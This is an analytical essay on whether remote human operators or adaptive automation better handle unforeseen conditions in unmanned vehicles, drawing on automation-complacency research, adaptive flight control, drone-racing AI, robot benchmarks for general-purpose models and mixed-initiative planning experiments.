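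The best-known deaths in this debate involve Patriot air defence missiles, although a Patriot battery is not an unmanned vehicle and its crew sits close to the launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The system had classified the returning Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, blamed uncritical trust in automation and training that drilled crews in procedures but did little to teach them when to doubt the system.

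The comparison suggests that this kind of failure can happen without distance, since these crews had no satellite delay or narrow video link. It cannot show how common the failure is, because people study the two cases for their disastrous outcomes, and a crew that correctly held fire would have attracted much less attention.

### Rusty skills and sudden work

Manual skill fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner again, and then cannot tell whether the process is swinging because of a fault or their own clumsy corrections.

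Losing manual skill matters less for many drones than it did for the plants Bainbridge described. If the autopilot always keeps the aircraft stable, the operator may never need to fly by hand. But the operator still needs the knowledge behind the skill. Only someone who knows how the aircraft moves will think of banking to tip the camera towards a bridge, and Bainbridge argued that people build such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. She noted a concern that early automated plants relied on the experience of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. An air force that moves fighter pilots to drone consoles may be doing the same. This is a plausible inference from plants to drones, but it isn't based on any measurement of how fast drone operators' knowledge decays.

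Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) write in *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that operators of highly automated systems suffer from having too little to do as well as too much, and that moving between the two can cause short bursts of very heavy work. An operator looking after three aircraft may have little to do for an hour. If the weather then worsens around all three, each needs a new route at the same moment, and the operator has to work out where every aircraft is before choosing any of the routes.

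People take shortcuts under this sort of pressure. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Mosier and colleagues in which airline pilots short of time decided faster but less accurately, because they relied on the most noticeable cues and left others unused. Draper and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that an abnormal situation will "inevitably" overload an operator who relies almost fully on automation. A single change of orders, such as the call about the trucks, is abnormal but not overwhelming. Hooey and colleagues also point out that researchers still struggle to define where a comfortable workload becomes overload, which makes Draper's claim hard to test.

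Automation can also relieve a busy operator. In an experiment reported by Chen and colleagues, one person had to find and shoot at targets while looking after a ground robot. Performance suffered when the person had too many complex tasks at once, but a robot that could do some of its own driving let the person concentrate on the harder work. The danger comes when the operator suddenly has to take back the work that the automation had been doing.

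### Routine performance against performance after a failure

Loss of attention, awareness and skill should all make people perform worse when the automation stops. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the general rule that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

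The rule comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and another colleague, which combined 18 experiments from several fields. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A score of 1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

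| What the experiments measured | Average score |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after people had to resume the task by hand | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance was the clearest result. The loss after a failure was smaller but statistically significant, and the drop in workload was not significant. Individual experiments gave conflicting results, and in some, more automation made no difference to how well people took over. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing what to do. On the invented flight, that would mean going from software that highlights truck-like shapes to software that picks the road to search.

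Researchers disagree about whether the rule holds for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). In an earlier exchange with David Kaber, who studies levels of automation, they had argued that complex systems are essentially unpredictable and differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one cannot simply carry over to the other. Wickens and colleagues answered that the simulator study had not properly tested the effect. The disagreement matters for drones because military crews are trained professionals, like the operators in the simulator.

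Both sides also studied something narrower than Taylor's claim. In the meta-analysis, participants who took over were resuming a task they already knew how to do. Adapting to an unforeseen condition may require a new plan. People who are bad at resuming control might still be good at devising a plan, or they might equally be worse at it, since a new plan requires more understanding of the situation.

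### Delay, the keyhole and the missing senses

Distance would delay even an alert operator in full practice. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a picture sent through it from the aircraft takes about a quarter of a second to reach the ground station. The operator's command takes as long to go back. About half a second therefore passes between an event and the aircraft's response, even if the operator and all the equipment react instantly.

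Suppose a gust sets the aircraft rocking once a second. The operator sees the left wing low and commands a roll to the right. By the time the command arrives, the right wing is low, so the correction makes the rocking worse. For this reason Draper and colleagues compared the delay with how fast the vehicle moves. A delay that is harmless for a slow boat may be intolerable for a small aircraft. They also noted that delays can vary, which is worse because an operator cannot learn to allow for a delay that keeps changing.

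Delay affects moment-to-moment control of the vehicle most and management of the mission least. It rules out some improvised flying, but the operator can still respond to new orders, and half a second makes almost no difference to someone deciding which road to search.

Narrow bandwidth and limited sensors do more harm to the outer loops. Draper and colleagues' "keyhole" view can lead to a bad decision because the operator doesn't see what is just outside the picture. A camera with a ten-degree field of view, pointing straight down from 1,000 metres, covers a strip of ground about 175 metres wide. If the trucks have pulled into a wood 200 metres from the road, the operator can see clearly that the road is empty and wrongly report that the column has gone.

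A remote operator also loses most of the sounds and movements that a pilot notices without trying. Draper and colleagues observed that operators received feedback almost entirely through their eyes. Vibration or a change in engine noise can alert a pilot who is looking at something else, but a number on a screen helps only an operator who reads it. Draper and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that adding sound and touch to the control station would improve awareness, but they gave no results. All of these limits apply even before jamming or terrain breaks the link.

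### Training, displays and better-informed crews

People who favour keeping operators in control can accept much of this and reply that training will fix the problem. Instructors can inject failures into a simulated mission so that operators practise taking over and learn that the automation is fallible. Bainbridge favoured regular practice, either at the real controls for a short part of each shift or in a simulator. She warned against making the real automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

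Her doubt about simulators concerns unforeseen faults, which nobody can simulate but which the adaptability argument relies on operators to handle. Research she cites found that teaching people to recognise known faults did not equip them to deal with unknown ones. She therefore recommended teaching general strategies and using events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Injected failures are a sensible way to keep up practised responses, but the claim that they help operators improvise rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

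Some experiments support changing the job itself. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013), participants supervised several simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with alerts to bring back their attention and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but might not suit those who could concentrate unaided. Another approach is to leave the person a real part of the task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation. Adjustable autonomy also aims to keep the person involved in the task.

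Better displays might restore some of the operator's awareness. Draper and colleagues recommended that the control station show the automation's current state, its plans and the reasons for its recommendations, while letting the operator assess the situation independently. Chen and colleagues give the example of a display with dotted lines that show what the automation is about to do. If the aircraft's planned route to the trucks appears as a line across a valley where troops have reported gunfire, the operator can object before the aircraft gets there. A NASA presentation on automation states that highly automated systems cause larger problems when they fail, and that this kind of transparency can reduce those problems.

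But a display helps only if the operator looks at it. Bainbridge predicted that operators would not watch a screen closely if the computer rarely failed. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Transparency is probably most useful to someone who already suspects a problem, and less useful for raising the suspicion.

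HFM-078 itself replied that a ground crew may be better informed than a crew on board. The operator looking for the trucks could have another drone's video, a weather map and a colleague on the phone to troops in the valley. Draper and colleagues gave no measurements to support this, and they assumed a control station that could filter and combine the information quickly. With such a station, the operator might well choose a better road than a pilot overhead would, but would still not notice the ice on the wings unless the aircraft had a sensor for it.

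## The case that vehicles can adapt by themselves

An aircraft that automatically corrected for ice on its wings would depend less on an operator to notice the ice. Engineers have built controllers that make such corrections and have tested them against winds, loads and damage that nobody had programmed into the software beforehand. On this view, the claim that automation cannot tolerate variability was true of programs with fixed rules but no longer holds for automation in general.

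The evidence that vehicles can adapt by themselves is much better for physical disturbances than for unfamiliar scenes or changes in the mission's purpose. Physical disturbances, such as gusts, ice, a heavy load or a broken wing, change how the vehicle moves. A scene is unfamiliar when it looks unlike the pictures the software learned from, as when snow covers the road the trucks are using. The mission's purpose changes when, for example, headquarters loses interest in the bridge and asks about the trucks.

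### Correcting an error without knowing its cause

Suppose a bird damages the aircraft's ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll it to one side, and each command now has half its usual effect. A very simple autopilot calculates the aileron command by multiplying the desired roll rate by a fixed number, called the gain, so the damaged aircraft rolls half as fast as it should. Real autopilots also increase the command when the aircraft rolls too slowly, which makes up for some of the loss.

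Adaptive control changes the gain itself during the flight. One common form has three parts.

1. A reference model describes how a healthy aircraft would respond. The simplest one is that the aircraft rolls at exactly the requested rate, r.
2. The controller measures the actual roll rate, y, and calculates the error between aircraft and model, e = y − r.
3. A rule changes the gain, k, to shrink the error: new k = k − γ × e × r.

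The constant γ (gamma) sets the size of each correction. The actual roll rate is y = b × k × r, where b is the strength of the ailerons. The controller never measures b. Before the bird strike, b and k are both 1. The strike reduces b to 0.5. The table uses a request of 10 degrees per second and a γ of 0.01.

| Moment | Gain k | Actual roll rate y | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bird strike | 1 | 10 | 0 |
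| Just after it | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| After one correction | 1.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| After two | 1.75 | 8.75 | −1.25 |
| After three | 1.875 | 9.375 | −0.625 |

Each correction halves the error, and the gain, k, approaches 2, which exactly makes up for ailerons at half strength. The rule doesn't refer to birds, so ice or a worn motor that halved the response would lead to the same correction, and the designers don't have to list the possible faults. Bainbridge worried that automation hides a growing problem by compensating for it, but a control station could warn the operator by showing that k has doubled.

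Fitts's remark that a machine's flexibility is limited to what its designers built in still applies, though less strictly. The designers of this rule did not foresee the bird, but they assumed that any fault would weaken the response without reversing it. If a mechanic had connected the ailerons backwards, b would be −0.5, and one correction under the same rule would make the error grow from −15 to −22.5.

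The corrections can also be too large. With γ at 0.05, the error after the bird strike would go from −5 to +7.5 and then to −11.25, so the aircraft would rock more violently each time. Even the original γ fails if the aircraft has to roll at 30 degrees per second to avoid a hillside, because a bigger request makes each correction bigger. Engineers can prevent this failure by scaling down the corrections for larger requests, but the example shows how a rule could pass every test that uses gentle maneuvers and still fail in an emergency.

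In 2008 the American company Rockwell Collins, working for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, flew a small unmanned copy of an F/A-18 fighter and jettisoned about 60 per cent of one wing in flight. Adaptive software regained control and landed the aircraft. Few pilots have to deal with worse damage. But the engineers had chosen the damage in advance, and one successful demonstration cannot show how often the software would cope with unplanned damage.

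### Learning from many winds and many aircraft

A real aircraft has far more than one variable, and wind pushes on it differently depending on its speed and angle. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used machine learning to work out beforehand what the controller should adjust. They flew a drone for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from zero to 6.1 metres per second, and a neural network learned from these 12 minutes the patterns of aerodynamic force common to all six conditions. During later flights the network stays fixed, and the controller changes only how much weight it gives each pattern, much as the simple rule changed k.

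In the test, the drone had to follow a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. The strongest wind was twice as fast as any in the training flights.

| Controller | Mean distance from the path in still air | In wind of 12.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with slow correction | 10.8 cm | 21.6 cm |
| L1, an adaptive method without learning | 4.2 cm | 21.3 cm |
| INDI, another adaptive method without learning | 6.3 cm | 10.1 cm |
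| Neural-Fly | 2.9 cm | 8.7 cm |

Neural-Fly's error tripled, but it grew gradually, even well outside the training conditions, whereas brittle automation would have failed abruptly. Learning mattered less than the averages might suggest, since INDI, which works without it, had an error within 1.4 centimetres of Neural-Fly's in the strongest wind. Indoors, cameras around the room gave the drone its position to within about a centimetre, which no military vehicle can expect. Outdoors, with satellite navigation and a breeze of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres.

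Neural-Fly learned mainly about wind. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) wanted one controller that could fly almost any quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They noted that a person can get used to an unfamiliar car in only a few tries, but most learned controllers fail after even small changes to the vehicle.

Eschmann and colleagues first simulated 1,000 quadrotors with different weights, motors and propellers, and trained a separate controller for each by trial and error. Then they trained a single small network to imitate all 1,000 controllers. This network receives no description of the aircraft it is flying. It has a memory of its recent commands and the movements that followed, so it can respond differently to a heavy drone that climbs slowly and a light one that climbs quickly. To check that the network estimates the properties of the aircraft, they tried to calculate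 the ratio of thrust to weight from the numbers in its memory. A linear formula gave a close estimate, which improved as a flight went on.

The network then flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without further training. On one, it strayed 19 centimetres from a fast figure-of-eight path, compared with 17 centimetres for a controller trained specially for that aircraft. It flew outdoors in gusts of up to 10 metres per second. When someone hit a hovering drone from below and tipped it more than 90 degrees, the drone lost height but recovered. The network also kept flying with mismatched propellers, although every simulated drone had four identical ones.

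Some drones bobbed up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the speed measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They concluded that the network relies too heavily on those measurements and mentioned drift in satellite navigation as one possible source of trouble. An enemy could exploit this weakness by jamming or falsifying satellite signals, but none of these flights included an enemy.

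Together these trials refute the general claim that automation cannot tolerate physical disturbances. They weaken the case for a remote operator less, because the operator was badly placed to help with such disturbances anyway. A satellite link delays every correction by about half a second, which is too long for a drone that has tipped past 90 degrees.

The invented numbers from the test for keeping the operator show how much a new controller could weaken the case for the operator. In that example, 20 missions in 1,000 met an unforeseen condition, and the operator with the good link saved 9 of them and lost about 5 others through error. Suppose 10 of the 20 are physical disturbances that the new controller can handle alone. If the operator's rescues were spread evenly over all 20, only 4.5 still need the operator, who now does slightly more harm than good. If none of the rescues were among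 the 10 physical cases, all 9 still need the operator, and the new controller doesn't weaken the case.

### Racing drones and unfamiliar scenes

Drone races test software and remote operators on the same course. The human pilots stand beside the track and fly using video from their drones, which they watch in headsets. Like remote operators in the military, they cannot feel the aircraft move.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced a drone called Swift against three human champions. Swift navigated with an onboard camera and motion sensors, and had learned to race by trial and error in simulation. The pilots had a week to practise on the seven-gate track. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost four races because it hit the opponent, four because it hit a gate, and two because it was slower.

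Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless called the human pilots "impressively robust". The pilots could crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. They could also cope when the light changed the look of the track. Swift's vision system could fail if the track did not look as it had in training.

This is some of the best support so far for the premise that people can still improvise from a remote console. The engineers who made the observation had built the competing machine, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the pilots. But the pilots had advantages that a drone crew eleven hours into watching a house does not: they were champions, their radio link was short, and each flight kept them fully occupied for only about a minute.

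In a comment on Swift reported in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon, a roboticist at Delft University of Technology, listed difficulties that software would need to handle before it could win in any conditions, including wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones. Less than two years later, de Croon's own group entered a competition in Abu Dhabi that removed some of Swift's advantages. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor, and banned the tracking equipment around the hall that Swift's team had used to refine its training. Each race was two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide.

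In April 2025 the Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while the fastest human time in the results was 19.14. None of its three human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, though the Delft drone didn't record one in the final either. At least two other AI teams lost to human pilots without finishing. According to TU Delft, its drone competed against 13 other autonomous drones at the event, so the victory is better evidence of what the best software could do than of what autonomous drones in general could do.

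The drone also coped with unplanned faults. A badly placed cable interfered with the camera and corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images on ten recorded flights. The software rejected images that did not match the drone's expected position, and in the meantime relied on the motion sensor and a model of how the drone flies. The drone completed the course with half the images corrupted. On the flight with 75 per cent corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

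Engineers still had to adapt the drone to another fault. Sharp turns pushed its accelerometer past its limit, and the false readings caused crashes. The engineers worked out the cause between flights, after those crashes, and wrote a correction. The controller that won the time trial completed two of four flights before the correction and all three afterwards.

Bahnam and colleagues also point out that their software depends on the gates being rectangular, while people "easily adapt to different gate shapes, with no training necessary". Their drone could not detect other drones, and it flew into one in a separate race with four drones on the track. So by 2025 software could beat champions in a new hall and despite bad camera faults, provided the things it had to recognise stayed the same. Military forces cannot count on that, because an enemy may cover trucks with branches or build dummy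 ones.

### Reasoning about a new situation

Racing controllers do not reason about what a strange object might be. Cummings argued in 2014 that this kind of work was beyond computers, and that people should keep tasks requiring knowledge-based reasoning, where no stored procedure fits. General-purpose AI models, which learn from large amounts of text and images, now do at least some of this reasoning.

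*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested whether Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, could operate an off-the-shelf robot dog. In August 2025 the model then available could not do the tasks alone, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. By June 2026 a newer version, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed. The human teams were Anthropic employees without robotics expertise, so the comparison is with capable beginners. Still, working out how to operate unfamiliar equipment is hard to classify as anything but knowledge-based behaviour.

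*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a broader test, in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints in ten tasks. A model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, where the room, lighting and other details had changed, such as the chess puzzle or the melody to play on a toy piano. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. But no model got all the laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

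Results on physical robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, against 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. General-purpose models also rank first and second in the index from Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of software built for robots. But Playground, which sells robot evaluations, says most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

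Cummings's statement is therefore out of date as a claim about what computers can do at all. Her advice to keep a person wherever uncertainty is high could still be right, because it depends on how reliably computers adapt. The robot tests used varied scenes, but only the kind of task the robots had practiced, and none involved an opponent.

Perception is a particular weakness. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than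 with text.

Counting mugs without steam is worryingly similar to counting trucks with their engines running. The figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The bigger concern is how to check the software's work. If software misreads the picture but reasons well from that misreading, it will produce a sensible plan for the wrong situation. An operator can also misread a picture, but two different kinds of observer are less likely to make the same mistake.

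### A new purpose for the mission

Adaptive controllers don't respond to a change of purpose. They keep the aircraft more accurately on its path to the bridge, even if the bridge no longer matters. Swift had the same limitation on a small scale. Its human opponents slowed down when they had a clear lead, to avoid crashing, but Swift flew for the fastest expected time whatever its position in the race. It had no information about its opponent, and its training had rewarded progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view.

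General-purpose models change this part of the argument most, because they accept goals in ordinary language. A model could take the message about the trucks, look at a map, choose a road and send new waypoints to the autopilot, even if no programmer had foreseen the order. Anthropic reports that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. This is the same division of labour as in supervisory control, except that the general-purpose model does the operator's job in the outer loop while fast, specialised software runs the inner ones.

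The tests do not yet show that a model handles a change of purpose well. In the humanoid trial, each attempt had only one goal. Nobody told the robot halfway through the laundry that the plants were now more important, or measured whether it would first put down what it was holding. An operator may also have to notice that the purpose should change before anyone gives an order. If the bridge has already collapsed when the aircraft arrives, a good operator will ask whether the commander would rather have pictures of the nearest ford.

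Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, connected Claude to a small camera drone over Wi-Fi. He names two constraints on putting this kind of intelligence into drones. Drones have to make most decisions within milliseconds, and they can carry little weight or power for computing. The first constraint matters less if an autopilot does the flying. The second is a reason to run large models on the ground instead of on the aircraft.

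A model on the ground reaches the vehicle through the same radio link as the operator, so jamming cuts off both. The chance that the link works, a in the earlier test, is the same for both. Such a model could replace the operator, but it would not make the vehicle able to adapt by itself. Only a model small enough to run on board could decide what to do about the trucks after the aircraft has dropped behind the ridge. The software that small drones have been shown to carry on board is still mostly the narrower kind, such as racing controllers and terminal guidance.

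### Rare events and certification

Sceptics can accept all these results and still object that they come from too few flights. The most reliable Delft controller succeeded on 88.4 per cent of 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to development work or hardware. That success rate is impressive at racing speed, but a force that lost an aircraft on one flight in nine would soon run out of them. The three successful flights after the accelerometer correction are even weaker evidence, because three successes in a row would happen about one time in 20 even if the true failure rate were 63 per cent.

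By the same calculation, engineers would need about 3,000 flights in a row without a loss to be 95 per cent confident that a controller loses fewer than one mission in 1,000. Those flights would also have to include rare conditions as often as real missions do, and engineers cannot plan tests for conditions they have not thought of. Simulation provides more flights, but only under conditions its designers included. In the Delft team's simulator, all the controllers succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, but the simulated crashes did not predict the real ones well because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision.

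Adaptive controllers are also harder to certify. An authority can check a fixed controller's response to a given situation once, but an adaptive controller's response also depends on what happened earlier in the flight, so the same gust can lead to different commands on different days. O'Connell and colleagues warn that adapting an entire neural network in flight could produce unpredictable outputs and make the aircraft unstable. Neural-Fly therefore changes only a few weights, for which they could prove that the error shrinks quickly to within a limit. The proof helps a certifier a good deal, as long as the real aircraft meets the proof's assumptions.

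Engineers can also cap how far the controller may adapt. In the bird example, a maximum gain of 3 would stop a faulty correction from running away. But ailerons with only a quarter of their strength need a gain of 4, so the cap would also prevent a full recovery from worse damage. Every limit that makes the controller easier to approve also reduces the range of conditions it can handle.

The problem is less well defined for general-purpose models because they can attempt almost anything. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, warns that language models may control robots less reliably than established systems do, which matters most where safety is at stake. It also predicts that engineers will probably overcome this.

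Operators would find it just as hard to meet the demand for thousands of trials, since nobody has watched drone crews through 3,000 unforeseen emergencies either. Air forces qualify a pilot after a modest number of simulated failures, assuming that someone who handles those sensibly will handle others sensibly too. A long record supports that assumption for people, but the assumption is riskier for current models because, as Kelly and colleagues found, a model that can solve very hard problems may still miscount the mugs in a photograph.

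## Experiments on dividing the work between operator and planner

Many researchers who design controls for several vehicles at once think of adaptability as an ability that the operator and the planning software (the planner) have together. In *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2013) wrote that missions with several vehicles will need the computing ability of algorithms combined with "the judgment and adaptability of human supervisors". The operator sets goals and redirects the vehicles when something changes, and the planner works out which vehicle goes where.

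Suppose three aircraft were looking for the trucks. The operator would decide that the northern road matters most, and the planner would divide it into stretches that each aircraft has the battery to cover. Researchers can test the argument for operators by running the same mission with the planner alone and with an operator guiding it, then comparing the results.

### Ways to hand over a task

An early British scheme, PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), came out of fast-jet cockpit research in which Taylor took part. Its six levels ran from the pilot doing the whole task to the computer doing it automatically, much like Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. The pilot agreed a level for each task before the flight, as a kind of contract, and could change it in the air. For example, a pilot might let the computer release decoys by itself but insist on approving any change of route.

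This kind of contract specifies who acts, but the pilot still needs a way to tell the computer what to do. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* compares the operator to a manager who can give a capable subordinate either loose guidelines or detailed instructions. Miller lists five kinds of instruction, which the table applies to the trucks.

| What the operator gives the software | On the search for the trucks |
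|---|---|
| A goal | Find out how many trucks there are |
| A plan | Fly up the eastern road and back down the western one |
| Something to avoid | Stay out of the valley where troops heard gunfire |
| Something to include | Pass over the crossroads on the way |
| A policy for weighing outcomes | A good count matters more than a full battery reserve |

*Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes the best-known design for delegation, which is modeled on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players already know most of what it involves. In Miller's prototype for unmanned combat aircraft, the operator picks "Airfield Denial" and marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software has a stored outline of the mission (fly in, attack, leave) and fills in the rest. These five selections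 can be enough to produce a plan for several aircraft. The operator can also specify any part in more detail, and the software reports problems, such as a target too far away for the fuel on board.

Delegation should keep operators engaged because they have to think about the mission to give instructions. An operator who has just chosen the crossroads as a waypoint knows why the aircraft is heading there. But operators can only call a play quickly if somebody has already written it. Miller wanted operators to be able to create new top-level plays, which the prototype did not yet allow. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) thought that preset plays might be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions. An operator whose situation fits no play has to build the plan from smaller steps, which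 takes time.

Policies, by contrast, are useful because an operator can issue them long before anyone knows what will happen. Each rule in a policy has a value, and the software adds up the values that apply to each option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that counting the trucks adds 10 points, flying over the valley with the gunfire subtracts 8, and landing with a nearly empty battery subtracts 6. The aircraft then loses its link behind the ridge. Flying home scores 0, continuing up the valley scores 2 (10 − 8), and taking the long way round scores 4 (10 − 6), so the aircraft goes round. The policy lets the aircraft apply a little of the operator's judgement even without the link. But if a friendly helicopter is using the same route, the policy helps only if somebody thought to give that a value.

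Under adjustable autonomy, either the operator or the software can change the division of work during a mission. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) calls a system adaptable if the operator makes the change and adaptive if the software does. Adaptable systems give the operator one more decision to make, perhaps at the busiest moment. Adaptive systems avoid this, but they can surprise an operator who did not expect the software to take over a task or hand one back. The paper suggests that, at least at first, adaptive software should ask permission or announce what it is about to do, so that the operator can refuse.

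### Four vehicles and a short-sighted planner

Cummings wrote in 2014 that coaching could improve the results of search robots by up to 50 per cent, a figure from an experiment she and three engineers had run. In that experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012), each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked those they found and destroyed the hostile ones. The operator identified each target, approved every weapon launch, and could mark areas of the map for the vehicles to search.

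Each vehicle carried its own copy of the planner, and the copies divided tasks by auction. A vehicle calculated how much a task would improve its own schedule and sent this number to the others as a bid. The highest bidder got the task. The vehicles needed to exchange little information, so they could divide ten tasks in less than a second. They could also continue a plan if they lost contact with the operator.

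To search for new targets, the planner divided the map into cells and estimated the probability that each one contained a target. When a sensor covered a fraction f of a cell, the planner multiplied that cell's probability by 1 − f. A cell with a 40 per cent chance of containing a target would drop to 20 per cent after a sensor had covered half of it. Between observations, the planner allowed for targets moving from one cell to another. A vehicle with time to spare took the path with the highest total probability.

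The planner looked only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. If a vehicle has three choices at each waypoint, there are 81 possible paths of four waypoints but 59,049 of ten. As a result, a vehicle could keep searching nearby cells while a more promising area lay just beyond that range. An operator who saw this on the map could mark the area, and the planner would choose which vehicle to send.

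The researchers trained 31 people for about half an hour and gave each of them three ten-minute sessions. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session, a button turned green and a sound played to prompt the operator to compare the current plan with a new one. The operator could accept the new plan, reject it, or try adding tasks to see what the planner would do. The planner could typically find a better plan every ten seconds, but the researchers held these plans back until the next prompt.

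For comparison, one person played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 sessions. This person opened every new plan when prompted, accepted it, and never marked an area to search.

| Measure | Operators who worked with the planner, compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every prompting interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no significant difference at 120 |
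| Time that targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement on the planner, which managed 79–99% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The operators changed about 30 per cent of the plans. They were busy for 44 per cent of the time on average, well below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer. They helped with deciding where to look and when to look again, but made no difference to tracking, which takes fast and precise calculation.

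### Who took part, and what could not go wrong

The comparison included only nine of the 31 participants. These nine considered new plans when prompted, as the researchers had asked, and performed significantly better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. Leaving out people who did not collaborate is reasonable in a study of what collaboration can achieve, but an armed force deciding whether to staff a console needs to know how all its operators would perform.

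Cummings and colleagues did not compare the other 22 with the obedient operator. If the nine found 150 targets for every 100 that the obedient operator found, and the other 22 averaged about 80, the whole group would have done no better than the planner with an obedient operator. This is possible, since earlier work by some of the same researchers found that people who refuse to work with the planner can make the whole system perform worse.

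The nine also played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Half an hour of training is a poor guide to how much a military course could improve those attitudes, and these results are weak evidence of how trained military operators would work with a planner.

The prompts may have put the planner at a disadvantage too. With the obedient operator, the area searched increased as the prompts became less frequent. Cummings and colleagues think this was because the vehicles received new tasks less often and so had more spare time to search. The fairest comparison is therefore at the 120-second interval, where the planner did best. The operators no longer covered more ground at that interval, but they still found over 20 per cent more targets. Their advantage in finding targets is therefore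 fairly convincing, at least for these nine people.

It is less clear how much of the gain would remain with a better planner. The planner looked only four waypoints ahead because computing time was limited, and it could look further on a faster computer. Even a simple rule that occasionally sent a vehicle to the largest unsearched area might have found some of the extra targets.

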